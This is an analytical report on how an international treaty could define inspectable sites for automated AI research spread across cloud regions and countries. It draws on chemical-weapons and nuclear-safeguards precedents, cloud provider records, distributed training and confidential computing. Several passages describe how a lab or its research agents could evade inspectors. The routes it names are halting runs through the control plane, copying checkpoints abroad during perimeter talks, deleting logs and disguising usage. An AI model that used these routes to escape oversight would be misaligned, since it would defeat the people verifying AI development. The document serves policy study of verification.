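# Defining the inspectable site when AI research runs across cloud regions and countries

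## What is an inspectable site, and why does cloud computing make it hard to define?

An on-site inspection is a visit by officials from outside a country to check whether that country is keeping an international agreement. The inspectable site is whatever the agreement entitles those officials to enter or examine, with a stated boundary. Nuclear and chemical arms-control treaties have relied on such visits for decades, and most proposals for an international limit on AI development would use them too. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found that seven included on-site inspectors. Their paper covers technical feasibility but not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

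An inspector first needs to know where to go. A factory has one address, but an AI research project that rents its computers from a cloud company may have several, in different countries, and the lab that runs the project may own none of the buildings. No treaty now gives anyone a right to inspect AI research, so any account of how such a right would work has to be an analysis that draws on arms control, the law on data held abroad and the practice of regulators in other fields.

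### What an inspection is for

Governments ask for inspections when evidence gathered from a distance leaves doubts they won't accept. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the dispute over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismology could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the Americans wanted seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The talks produced no comprehensive ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which could not be verified without intrusive inspection.

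With AI, the uncertainty would be about what a set of chips is computing. A satellite can photograph a data centre's roof and cooling equipment but not the work inside. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors examine the hardware by hand and question employees about their work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today and as the method with the strongest precedent, but also calls it labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors would therefore have little time to waste on visits to the wrong building.

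A country that grants access also takes a risk. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* warns that a verifier with its own AI labs could use an inspection to spy on rivals' methods. In a rented data centre, an inspection may also expose the secrets of other customers who have no part in the agreement. A government is therefore unlikely to accept a general duty to show "relevant facilities" with the details left until the day of the visit.

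An agreement therefore has to settle the place, the boundary and the responsible state before anyone travels. If it fixes neither the place nor a rule for picking one, the country under suspicion can dispute whether a building qualifies while someone inside erases the evidence. If it does not define the perimeter, meaning the agreed outer boundary of the place, the two sides will argue at the gate over which halls and records count. The responsible state matters because treaties bind governments and do not directly bind companies. The country whose government has to secure access for the inspectors, explain what they find and bear the consequences of a violation is called the inspected state.

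These problems are most serious in a challenge inspection, which one party requests at short notice because it suspects a violation. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows such inspections at any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal, and that no state has yet used this right. One reason, according to AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, is that states tend not to invoke formal challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. The Convention's inspection right is broad, but it still assumes that a facility is a place in one country.

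### Automated research and the calls to pace it

Automated AI research is AI development in which AI systems do the work of human researchers. These systems, called research agents, write code, run experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement enters into force.

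Capable AI agents would change what an inspector could find. Most AI research now needs both scarce experts and computing capacity, but Scher argues that once agents are capable enough, it will need only computing capacity. Interviewing staff would presumably reveal less, since no employee would need to know what every agent did. Agents are also very easy to copy and harder to detect than people, though closely monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring a person.

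So inspections focus mainly on the machines, and a project may need only a few. Scher cites a 2025 estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than eight H100-equivalents to develop. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip. Eight are more than an average consumer owns, but a small company could easily obtain them. Testing whether an idea still works at full scale takes far more computing capacity, which makes the work easier to detect.

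The models this research produces are portable too. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters, the numbers that training has adjusted. Anyone with a checkpoint and suitable chips can restart the model somewhere else.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI labs signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The think tank IFP has since recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

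The US government so far has a voluntary accord with AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. The accord set no dates, but in early December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

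An auditor hired by a company enters under a contract with that company, which gives no foreign government the right to send anyone, so the auditor is not an inspector in the arms-control sense. The six signatories include Google, which is a large cloud provider as well as an AI lab, but not Amazon or Microsoft, which run the two largest clouds.

Governments have taken some steps to coordinate on AI, but not towards inspections, and no inspection treaty for AI exists. In September, twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global oversight body, but the United States did not join them (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). The same month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, at a summit that CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes as bringing no major breakthroughs.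 In November they agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

### What the cloud takes apart

Cloud computing means renting computing resources over a network from a shared pool that customers can draw on and release quickly. This is the core of the standard definition, which Mell and Grance (2011) wrote for the US government's standards agency in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*. The provider is the company that runs the data centre or rents out its capacity. The tenant is the customer, here an AI lab, which decides what runs on the rented machines. When a tenant rents raw computing capacity, it controls the operating systems, stored data and applications, while the provider controls the underlying hardware. To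 find out which machines did the work and what the work was, an inspector would need information or access from both the provider and the tenant.

Mell and Grance also describe a "sense of location independence", meaning that customers generally do not know exactly where their resources are but may be able to choose a country, state or data centre. In practice, customers usually choose a cloud region, which is a provider's group of data centres in one area. The definition is fifteen years old and covers all kinds of customers. A lab that reserves thousands of chips for months will normally know where they are, but the many smaller jobs its agents launch can run wherever there is spare capacity.

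Tenants start, stop and move this work through the control plane, a layer of software separate from the machines that do the computing. Amazon's documentation page *Control planes and data planes* gives launching a virtual server and creating a storage area as examples of control-plane actions. A person or research agent with the right credentials can take such actions from another country. The control plane also has its own location. A guide on AWS re:Post, Amazon's support site, is titled *Reducing control plane dependencies in us east 1*, which suggests that customers can come to depend on control software in a single American region.

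A chemical plant stands in one country, and its owner usually has an office there. Managers on the premises decide what it makes, and the local authorities can enforce local law on the plant, its owner and its managers. Inspectors who go to the plant therefore reach the equipment, the owner, the people in charge and the government with jurisdiction together. In cloud computing, the machines, their owner and the people directing the work can be in three different countries, and the law of a fourth may apply.

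Outsiders can at present find out who owns AI chips much more easily than where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it identified house only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch looked only for large facilities, so a fuller search would find more. Knowing a chip's owner and address would not reveal who directs the work, because the cloud tenant may own no chips and employ no one in the building.

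As for whose law applies, more than one state usually has a claim, on two different grounds.

Territorial jurisdiction is a state's authority over people, property and events within its borders. It allows the country where a data centre is located to search the building, and it is why foreign inspectors need that country's consent to enter.

Nationality jurisdiction is a state's authority over its citizens and over companies formed under its law, even when they act abroad. It lets a state order such a company to hand over records or stop a computing job in another country, but it doesn't give the state's officials the right to enter a building there.

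The host state is the country where a data centre is located, and the home state is the country where a lab or provider has its headquarters. For the chemical plant, the two are often the same.

### One project in four countries

Suppose an AI lab and its cloud provider are both headquartered in country A. The lab trains its models on chips in the provider's data centre in country B. Its research agents run in a cloud region in country C, where the provider also stores their logs, and a backup checkpoint is stored in country D. A, B and C are parties to an agreement that restricts automated AI research, but D is not.

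| Country | What is there | Role | Party to the agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Headquarters of the lab and the provider | Home state | Yes |
| B | Training chips | Host state | Yes |
| C | Research agents and their logs | Host state | Yes |
| D | Backup checkpoint | Host state | No |

The example is simplified but plausible. Frontier data centres outside a lab's home country are already a subject of security policy, as in Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*.

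Suppose another party suspects the lab of using its agents to develop a forbidden training method and requests an inspection. If the site is the building that holds the chips, the inspectors go to B. They need B's consent, and they may find racks of machines and a few technicians who work for the provider and have never dealt with the lab. The record of what the agents tried is in C. If the site is the lab's own premises, the inspectors go to A, where they find offices. If the site is the whole project, wherever its parts are, it includes a storage system in D, whose government has made no commitments.

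It is just as unclear which country should be the inspected state. B controls physical access to the building, but its government may never have heard of the project and could reasonably object to answering for it. A has nationality jurisdiction over both companies and could order them to cooperate, but it cannot admit anyone to a building in B. C could say that it only hosts software that one foreign company runs for another.

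The work can also move during the argument. If the lab learns of the request, someone in A or an agent in C can use the control plane to halt the training in B. The lab can then resume training from the copy in D, on chips there or in any other country where it can rent enough of them.

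## Where does an automated research project physically sit, and what can be seen from each place?

Nobody outside a lab has a full map of its computing, but contracts, a share prospectus and satellite images reveal much of it. The leading labs already rent machines from many companies at once. Most of the large sites that outsiders have found are in the United States, so the four-country project in the example above is more geographically spread out than is usual today, but it doesn't involve more companies.

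### Where the labs' computers are

Anthropic's arrangements are the best documented, because the company is preparing to go public and had to disclose its main commitments. Its three main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Between May and October 2026 it also agreed to take up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceX through 2029. It must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it doesn't use the machines (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

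Anthropic has also built what it calls an orchestration layer, software that decides which work runs on which chips at which provider. A single project's experiments could therefore run on several companies' machines on the same day, and each company would see only the part run on its own machines.

The chips and the building may also come from different companies. In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of data centres in Texas, New York and elsewhere, which it is developing with Fluidstack, a British firm (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US*). Epoch AI found that lenders were financing the chips and the data centres separately. Anthropic leases more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and leases five data centres from Fluidstack to house them. Forlini describes a wider programme, Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the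 land and power, manage the data centres and lease the capacity to Anthropic. An inspector who asked for "the provider" at such a site might have to deal with the company that leases out the chips, the one that runs the building, or both.

OpenAI's suppliers are just as varied. It has a six-year contract with TensorWave for 457 megawatts of AMD chips (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*) and has leased an entire 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). One gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) would power a city the size of San Diego.

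The table lists some of the two labs' largest sites. The West Virginia figures come from The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. The other figures are estimates by Epoch AI, some from its directory pages *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* and *OpenAI Stargate UAE*.

| Lab | Site | Owner of the chips, or company behind the building | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW |
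| Anthropic | Monarch campus, West Virginia | Nscale, of London | About 460 MW, under a six-year contract |
| OpenAI | Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW |
| OpenAI | Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | None yet; 2,000 MW projected for late 2028 |
| OpenAI | New Mexico | Oracle | Under construction; 5.1 million H100-equivalents projected for late 2028 |
| OpenAI | Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates | G42 (likely) | None as of November 2026; 1,000 MW projected for early 2028 |

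A project can be international even if it sits entirely in the United States. At the West Virginia site, the lab and the building are American, but the provider, Nscale, has its home state in the United Kingdom, which could claim jurisdiction over Nscale's records on the basis of nationality.

Another difficulty, in Abilene, is that inspectors with a mandate for one company's buildings would have another company's next door. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had planned to expand there but sent the capacity elsewhere, and that Microsoft has since partnered with the developer Crusoe on an adjacent 900-megawatt site.

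The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing power and include two in Malaysia. The list covers only very large facilities, so it is weak evidence about where smaller experiments run.

The largest foreign project is in the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025 the US and UAE presidents attended the unveiling of a one-gigawatt data centre there, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*). G42, an Emirati company that the country's national security adviser controls, leads the project. Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts this month.

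In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. According to people who spoke to Reuters, Emirati officials are now likely to replace the planned single campus with a network of sites across the Emirates, and are considering putting some of them underground (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). G42 says that work is going as planned. If the sources are right, the changes that make the data halls harder to bomb will also make them harder to find, photograph and visit for inspection.

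Any list of sites would also go out of date quickly. For example, either side can end Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, and can first give that notice in January 2027 for one agreement and in March for the other (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*).

### One research cycle, step by step

Suppose a lab asks an agent to find ways to make training cheaper, and the agent tests one idea on a small model. This work would typically use the following machines.

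| Step | Machines | Connections needed | Record that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | A server or rack of AI chips that runs the agent's model | Very fast inside the rack, ordinary beyond it | The agent's instructions and written output, if the lab keeps them |
| Write the code | Ordinary servers that store the code and let the agent test it | Ordinary | A version history with times and account names |
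| Launch the experiment | The control plane, then anything from a few AI chips to thousands | Ordinary for the command, fast among the chips that share the experiment | The provider's log of the request, a bill, the lab's settings file |
| Read the result | Storage, and the agent's own machines | Ordinary | Measurements, error messages and the agent's comments |
| Save a checkpoint | A storage system, possibly in another region | Enough capacity to copy a large file | The file itself, and a log of who saved or copied it |

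The agent can run on a different continent from the experiment. It sends short commands and reads back text and numbers, and a delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters when the experiment takes hours. A lab could run thousands of agents in several countries, with each group using its own copy of the model. The agents would need a shared store of code and results, and credentials for the control plane.

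While the agent thinks and writes, its chips are doing inference, which means running a trained model rather than training one. Brookings points out that developers have a reason to put inference capacity near customers abroad, because it shortens the wait for an answer. Machines in such a region could also run research agents, so a lab could do research there without building anything that looked like a research centre.

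Checkpoints are larger but still easy to move. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and less than three minutes at 100. A checkpoint that lets a lab resume training is several times larger, because it also holds the training software's working values. Even so, a lab with fast network connections could move one abroad well before a foreign inspection team arrived.

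### Why training holds chips together, and how far apart they can now be

In the standard way of training a large model, every chip works from the same set of parameters. The chips process different examples, calculate how the parameters should change, and combine their results before any of them starts the next step, so one slow or broken chip holds up the rest. A frontier model is also too big for a single chip, so it is split across a group of chips that exchange partial results many times within a step. Each group has to stay in one rack or hall, on short and very fast links.

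Groups that each hold a whole copy of the model can be further apart, because they need to combine their results only once per step. Distance adds little delay, since a signal crosses 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre in about 24 milliseconds. The volume of data is the bigger problem. If the trillion-parameter model took one step every ten seconds, each site would have to send roughly two terabytes per step, or 1.6 terabits per second, which would require dedicated fibre.

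A large company can afford such fibre. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that Microsoft alone has signed more than $10 billion of fibre contracts to connect its data centres (Transformer, *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*). In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites linked by a 4,800-kilometre network, and judged it technically feasible. That run is hypothetical, but labs have trained models across multiple sites. Google DeepMind used several data centres for its first Gemini model, although it is unclear how many there were or how far apart.

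Labs spread training across sites mainly to get enough electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) put the largest training runs at well above 100 megawatts and cited projections of five gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to obtain in one place. By 2025, several labs were already training across more than one data centre.

Newer methods also reduce the traffic. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team at Google (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, builds on an earlier method, DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, H, before it compares notes with the others. With M sites, the shared correction is the average distance that the copies have moved since they last synchronised:

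Δ = (1/M) × Σ [θₘ(t − H) − θₘ(t)]

Here θₘ(t) denotes the parameters at site m after t steps, and Σ sums over the sites. The training software then uses Δ to update the shared model. Total traffic falls by a factor of H. In the example above, with H set at 100, the average drops from 1.6 terabits per second to 16 gigabits per second, which an ordinary commercial line can carry. A later version sends the parameters in fragments at staggered times to avoid bursts of traffic.

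The 2026 method also doesn't have to wait for every site. A central program, the syncer, collects fragments from the sites that are ready, as long as a minimum number have reported, and leaves the others out of that round. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that fails can rejoin later.

The team tested this by simulating breakdowns. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 2.4 million chips will have a failure about every 13 seconds. In the simulation, a single tightly linked cluster that large did useful work 40 per cent of the time, even with software that could continue on fewer chips. When the team split the same number of chips into 16 independent groups, this rose to 86 per cent. The resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. The experiments used thousands of real chips, not millions, so they are good evidence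 that the method works but weaker evidence of how it would behave at the largest scale.

A run of this kind would be hard for an inspector to stop. Every participating site holds its own copy of the model, and the software treats the loss of a site as a routine fault. If inspectors closed the hall in country B, the run could continue in other countries with somewhat less capacity. But an inspection at any one site could find a nearly current copy of the model. The syncer would be the most useful thing to locate, because it must communicate with every site.

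Training over the ordinary internet, on machines that belong to many different people, is much further behind. Epoch AI estimated that the largest models companies had trained this way used about a thousandth of the computing of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The comparison is somewhat old, since Grok 4 dates from 2025. For now, a frontier training run still needs large data centres, and the parties to an agreement can hope to find those even if one run uses a dozen of them.

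### What the building shows

An observer can estimate a data centre's size from outside. Epoch AI combines satellite images with permits and company statements, then calculates the power, computing capacity and cost. Its dates are much less certain. For its November 2026 entry on the Abu Dhabi site, Epoch AI relied on a year-old satellite image and estimated the opening date partly by comparing the construction with that of a data centre in Ajman.

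A data center's owner is a poor guide to who uses it. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data center and develops its own models, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user.

Inspectors inside a data centre can count chips, read serial numbers, measure power use and follow cables to see which chips could work together. Nobody can tell from the road whether neighbouring buildings share a network. Epoch AI counts such buildings as one data centre if they have a common owner or operator, usually if they are less than 10 kilometres apart, but it notes that they may or may not be networked together.

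The inspectors could not see the purpose of the work by walking the aisles, so they could not tell which projects broke an agreement. The largest sites could hold a great many projects. Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could already carry out 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month in late 2025, according to Lee (2025) in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. Colossus 2, in Memphis, now has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, enough for more than 180,000 of the eight-chip projects that Scher mentions.

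### What the provider can see

A provider knows more, because it has to bill its customers and keep its machines running. The proposal to use this knowledge for AI regulation comes from Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They compare cloud providers to banks, which have to identify their customers and look out for suspicious payments, and to airlines, which check passengers and can refuse to let them board. They propose four roles:

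- **Securing:** the provider protects models and data against theft and attack.
- **Record keeping:** it keeps information on who used how much computing, and makes it available to the authorities when the law requires.
- **Verification:** it checks that customers are who they say they are and that their use of the machines matches what they have reported.
- **Enforcement:** it limits or cuts off customers who break the rules.

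Their assessment of what was feasible varied considerably by task. Providers already kept extensive records and could suspend an account. They could probably also distinguish a large training run from large-scale inference, and estimate how much computing it had used, from technical data that reveals no customer secrets. But without access to the customer's code or data, they could not verify what kind of data a model was training on or whether the customer had run a particular safety test. They also could not block one model while leaving the rest of the account running.

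Anthropic has acknowledged that such records are informative, warning investors that its cloud suppliers, who are also its competitors, might "gain insight" into its business and computing needs.

The distinction between training and inference is of limited use for automated research, because an agent designing a forbidden experiment and a chatbot answering a customer are both doing inference. A provider might see that a lab was running a lot of inference in country C but be unable to tell which of the two it was. The experiments themselves could be small, and Heim and colleagues suggest that safety rules could exempt customers who use little computing. A large lab would not qualify under its own name, but its small experiments would be hard to pick out from the rest of its usage. To gain the exemption, the lab would have to rent through other companies, which is why the identity checks matter.

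Network records may help more, because they can show that machines in B exchange data with machines in C at regular intervals, or that someone copied two terabytes to D last night. The regular exchange might be a training run spread across sites, and the copied data might be a checkpoint. A provider sees only the traffic that crosses its own network, so if a lab uses several providers, each would see only part of the pattern. Heim and colleagues anticipated this problem and asked for standard reports that an authority could combine across providers.

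### What encryption hides

Ordinary encryption protects data stored on a disk or crossing a network, but a machine normally has to decrypt the data in memory to compute with it. The cloud provider controls the hardware and the software that the tenant's programs run on, so in principle it could read the decrypted data.

Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory and holds the keys itself, which keeps out the provider's staff and management software. It can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded, and the tenant can check this before sending anything secret. Nvidia has offered the feature on its data-centre AI chips since the H100.

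If a lab used confidential computing throughout, its provider could not read the agents' instructions, the code, the training data or the model's parameters. The provider would still know which account had rented how many chips, where and for how long. It could also measure the chips' power use and see the size, timing and destination of network traffic, though not the content. Heim and colleagues wanted to classify work and count computation using largely the same information, so a provider could still do some of this despite the encryption. But a tenant could try to disguise its patterns of use, and Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems.

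The same technology could also help inspectors. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers might one day use it to prove specific facts about their work without revealing the rest. For instance, a lab might show that its chips had loaded only software that inspectors had approved. Such a proof would cover only the chips that took part in it, so inspectors could not use it to detect a rented cluster that the lab had not declared.

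### What has changed since 2024

Heim and colleagues built their main example on President Biden's executive order on AI, under which the US government was preparing to make providers identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the proposal lost the legal setting in which they had expected it to start.

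The industry has also moved away from the assumptions Heim and colleagues made. When they wrote, a lab typically relied on one or two very large cloud companies. They chose to focus more on the companies that own and operate data centres than on where the machines stand. That worked well while one company held the chips, the building and the billing records. At a leased Anthropic site, different firms may now hold these, and Anthropic's own software routes the work. Heim and colleagues did foresee one version of this, and wanted their rules to cover labs that supply their own computing so that nobody could escape the rules by calling it internal use.

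Outside observation has improved in the meantime. An inspectorate could start with Epoch AI's public estimates of where the big sites are and who uses them, then ask the companies for records that satellites cannot provide. Of the four roles, record keeping looks the most ready because it relies on data that providers already collect.

### What the lab itself holds

The most revealing evidence is in the tenant's own logs. Human researchers settle many things in conversation without recording them. Agents work through text and code, so a lab that keeps all its logs has a written account of what its agents tried, in what order, and often the reasons they gave. These logs could show both the outcome of the research and the method behind it, while a checkpoint usually shows only the outcome.

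The lab under suspicion controls its own logs. It chooses how long to keep them, and a person or an agent with sufficient permissions can delete them from anywhere. Inspectors would therefore want to compare them with records that the lab does not control. If the provider billed for 10,000 chip-hours in a week and the lab's logs account for 8,000, the inspectors can ask about the other 2,000. This comparison requires both sets of records, which in the four-country example belong to different companies and may be in different countries.

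The lab's offices have the least equipment but may be the best place to start. The contracts there should name every provider, and the administrators can list the accounts. The people who set the agents' goals also work there, even if they do not know about each experiment. Someone with the right permissions could sit at a desk in country A and open the logs in C and the list of checkpoints in D while the inspectors watched. C and D might well object that this amounted to a search on their territory.

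## How have earlier treaties drawn the boundary of a site?

Arms-control agreements differ in how they define what foreign inspectors may enter. The Chemical Weapons Convention starts from a factory, nuclear safeguards from a stock of material, and the nuclear test ban treaty from the location of an event. The main texts all predate the cloud industry, but some of their wording fits a data centre quite well.

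### The chemical plant

The Convention bans chemical weapons. It also opens commercial chemical plants to inspection because some of the substances they handle could be used in weapons. For these plants, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives three nested definitions. The right-hand column applies them to country B, where the lab in the four-country example trains its models.

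| Term | Definition | Nearest counterpart in B |
|---|---|---|
| Plant site | "the local integration of one or more plants" under "one operational control", with shared infrastructure such as offices, utilities, laboratories and warehouses | The provider's campus, with its substation, network rooms and offices |
| Plant | "a relatively self-contained area, structure or building" that contains one or more units | One data hall |
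| Unit | The equipment necessary to produce, process or consume a chemical | The chips and links that run one training job |

The definitions do not explain "local integration" or "one operational control", but together the two terms limit a plant site to one organisation's works in one place. The requirement of one operational control separates two rival companies' works that share a fence, and the requirement of local integration separates the factories that one company runs across a country.

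A plant also includes, where appropriate, the records of declared chemicals moving into, around and out of the site, so inspectors can claim access to those records as part of the plant. The equivalent in a data centre would be the logs of jobs and network traffic, which would help inspectors a great deal if the lab and the provider kept them in the building.

In the example they do not, so the site ends at the fence in B. The cloud region in C would be a separate plant site, even if the agents there launch the experiments in B. The lab's headquarters in A contains nothing like a unit. Offices count as part of a plant site only if they are at the same location as the plant, so the people who set the agents' goals would be outside every site. The storage system in D resembles a warehouse, but it would not be part of the site in B because warehouses must also be at the same location.

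### How the two sides settle a perimeter

A declared chemical plant has a recorded boundary, but a challenge inspection can go to undeclared places, so the two sides may have to agree on a boundary after the inspectors arrive. Part X of the annex, also on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the procedure.

The country requesting an inspection draws the first boundary, called the requested perimeter. It supplies a diagram tied to map coordinates, accurate to the nearest second if possible, which is about 30 metres of latitude. The line must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. If the line breaks these rules, the inspection team redraws it.

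The inspected state can accept the requested perimeter or propose an alternative one. The alternative must contain the whole of the requested perimeter, so the state cannot use it to exclude a building. It should also stay close to the requested perimeter, and the annex suggests that it meet at least two of three tests: its area is not significantly greater, the gap between the two lines is short and uniform, or part of the requested perimeter is visible from the alternative one.

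The perimeter the two sides agree on becomes final. If they have not agreed within three days of the team's arrival at the location, the alternative perimeter becomes final by default. The inspected state can therefore gain time and keep inspectors further from the buildings by stalling, but it still owes access within the requested perimeter. There is usually less to argue about at a declared facility. If the requested perimeter falls inside the declared boundary, the declared boundary is the final perimeter unless the inspected state agrees to a smaller one.

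During the talks, the inspectors watch the exits, from a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They can log, photograph and film departing vehicles, and inspect them within limits. They may not search people leaving the site or those people's private cars.

Once inside, the team works under managed access, in which the two sides negotiate how much of each place the inspectors see. The inspected state may cover equipment, log off computers or limit the inspectors to a sample of buildings that they choose. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has protected is unrelated to the suspected violation.

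A line 10 metres outside the wall would be as easy to draw around the data centre in B as around a chemical plant. Watching the gate would achieve much less, because a 10-gigabit line could send a trillion-parameter model abroad 160 times during three days of argument, and no camera at the exit would record it. An employee could also carry the file out on a drive in a pocket. An AI version of exit monitoring would have to cover the network cables and start when the host state learns of the request.

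The right to log off computers during an inspection would be harder to copy into an AI agreement, because computers are incidental to a chemical plant but are what inspectors would come to a data centre to examine. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows logging off only to protect information unrelated to chemical weapons, so an AI agreement could limit it to machines used by uninvolved customers. Someone would first have to identify those machines, and only the provider could readily do so. Sampling would be easier to copy, because inspectors could choose racks at random in the same way as buildings.

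### The nuclear facility and the site around it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs nuclear safeguards, which check that governments are not diverting civil nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards start with the material and classify the places that use it. The agreements reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) define a facility as a reactor, one of several named types of plant, or any location that customarily uses more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material. Any other location that customarily uses nuclear material is a "location outside facilities".

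The effective kilogram adjusts for how close the material is to being usable in a weapon. For plutonium it equals the weight. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the formula is:

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × (enrichment)²

One effective kilogram is equal to 25 kilograms of uranium at 20 per cent enrichment (25 × 0.2²), 400 kilograms at 5 per cent, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, which has a fixed multiplier of 0.0001. H100-equivalents weight AI chips in a similar way, but computing capacity is a weaker guide to danger because a few chips can be enough to test a forbidden idea.

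The IAEA worked with facilities before it adopted the site, which is a larger unit. Under the older agreements, inspectors on routine visits could go only to agreed "strategic points" and see the accounting records. If the state's information was inadequate, the IAEA could seek a special inspection elsewhere, but it had to consult the state and normally needed its agreement. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reports that events in Iraq in 1991 set off an intensive review of the whole system. That review led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, a model for a further agreement between a state and the IAEA.

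Under the Protocol, the inspected state draws the boundary of a site in the design information it gives the IAEA about a facility. The site also includes installations at the same location that provide or use essential services, such as waste treatment. Under the IAEA's non-binding *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), the state should describe every building and attach a map. The purpose is to make sure that no secret project is using the staff, equipment and services of a declared facility. The guidelines' sample declaration, written for an invented country, includes the cafeteria and the visitor centre.

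A state that draws its own boundary might be tempted to leave things out, so the guidelines ask it to explain any boundary that looks "idiosyncratic", for example because it bends around a building. Ruritania leaves out three buildings that used to be inside its line, explaining that it has sold them to private companies and that the new owners are willing to meet the inspectors. The sale alone would not justify the omission, since the guidelines advise against treating ownership as a factor.

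The imaginary state of Ruritania also declares an enrichment centre where an outside agency leases about a third of the floor space, rising to half by the following year. Ruritania keeps the building within the site and notes in its declaration that managed access may apply in some areas. This is a useful precedent for a rented data centre, but the agency occupies fixed rooms and the state reports changes once a year, whereas a cloud tenant's share of a data hall can change within an hour.

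According to the guidelines, a nuclear site will usually be continuous but can consist of two or more separate areas, for instance where a service it depends on stands apart from it. A state should also include computing services if the installation that provides them is next to the site.

In the European Union, *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (European Commission, 2025) requires a member state without nuclear weapons to share the decision on a nuclear site's boundary, defining a site as "an area delimited by the Community and a non-nuclear-weapon Member State". Scattered holders of small amounts of nuclear material may together form one site. The member state names a site representative to collect the information for the site declaration, but the operators are still responsible for its accuracy. The European Commission (2025) reports that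 the previous regulation, from 2005, had gradually become less effective, mostly because of progress in technology and changes in the nuclear sector. Definitions for data centres would probably need revising in much less than twenty years.

### When nuclear inspectors can go beyond the site

The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA weaker rights the further it goes from the declared site:

| Place | Why inspectors may go | If the state cannot provide access |
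|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a site | To check, selectively, that there is no undeclared material or activity | The Protocol offers no substitute |
| Other places the state has identified, such as research laboratories and makers of centrifuge parts | To resolve a question or an inconsistency in the state's information | It must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
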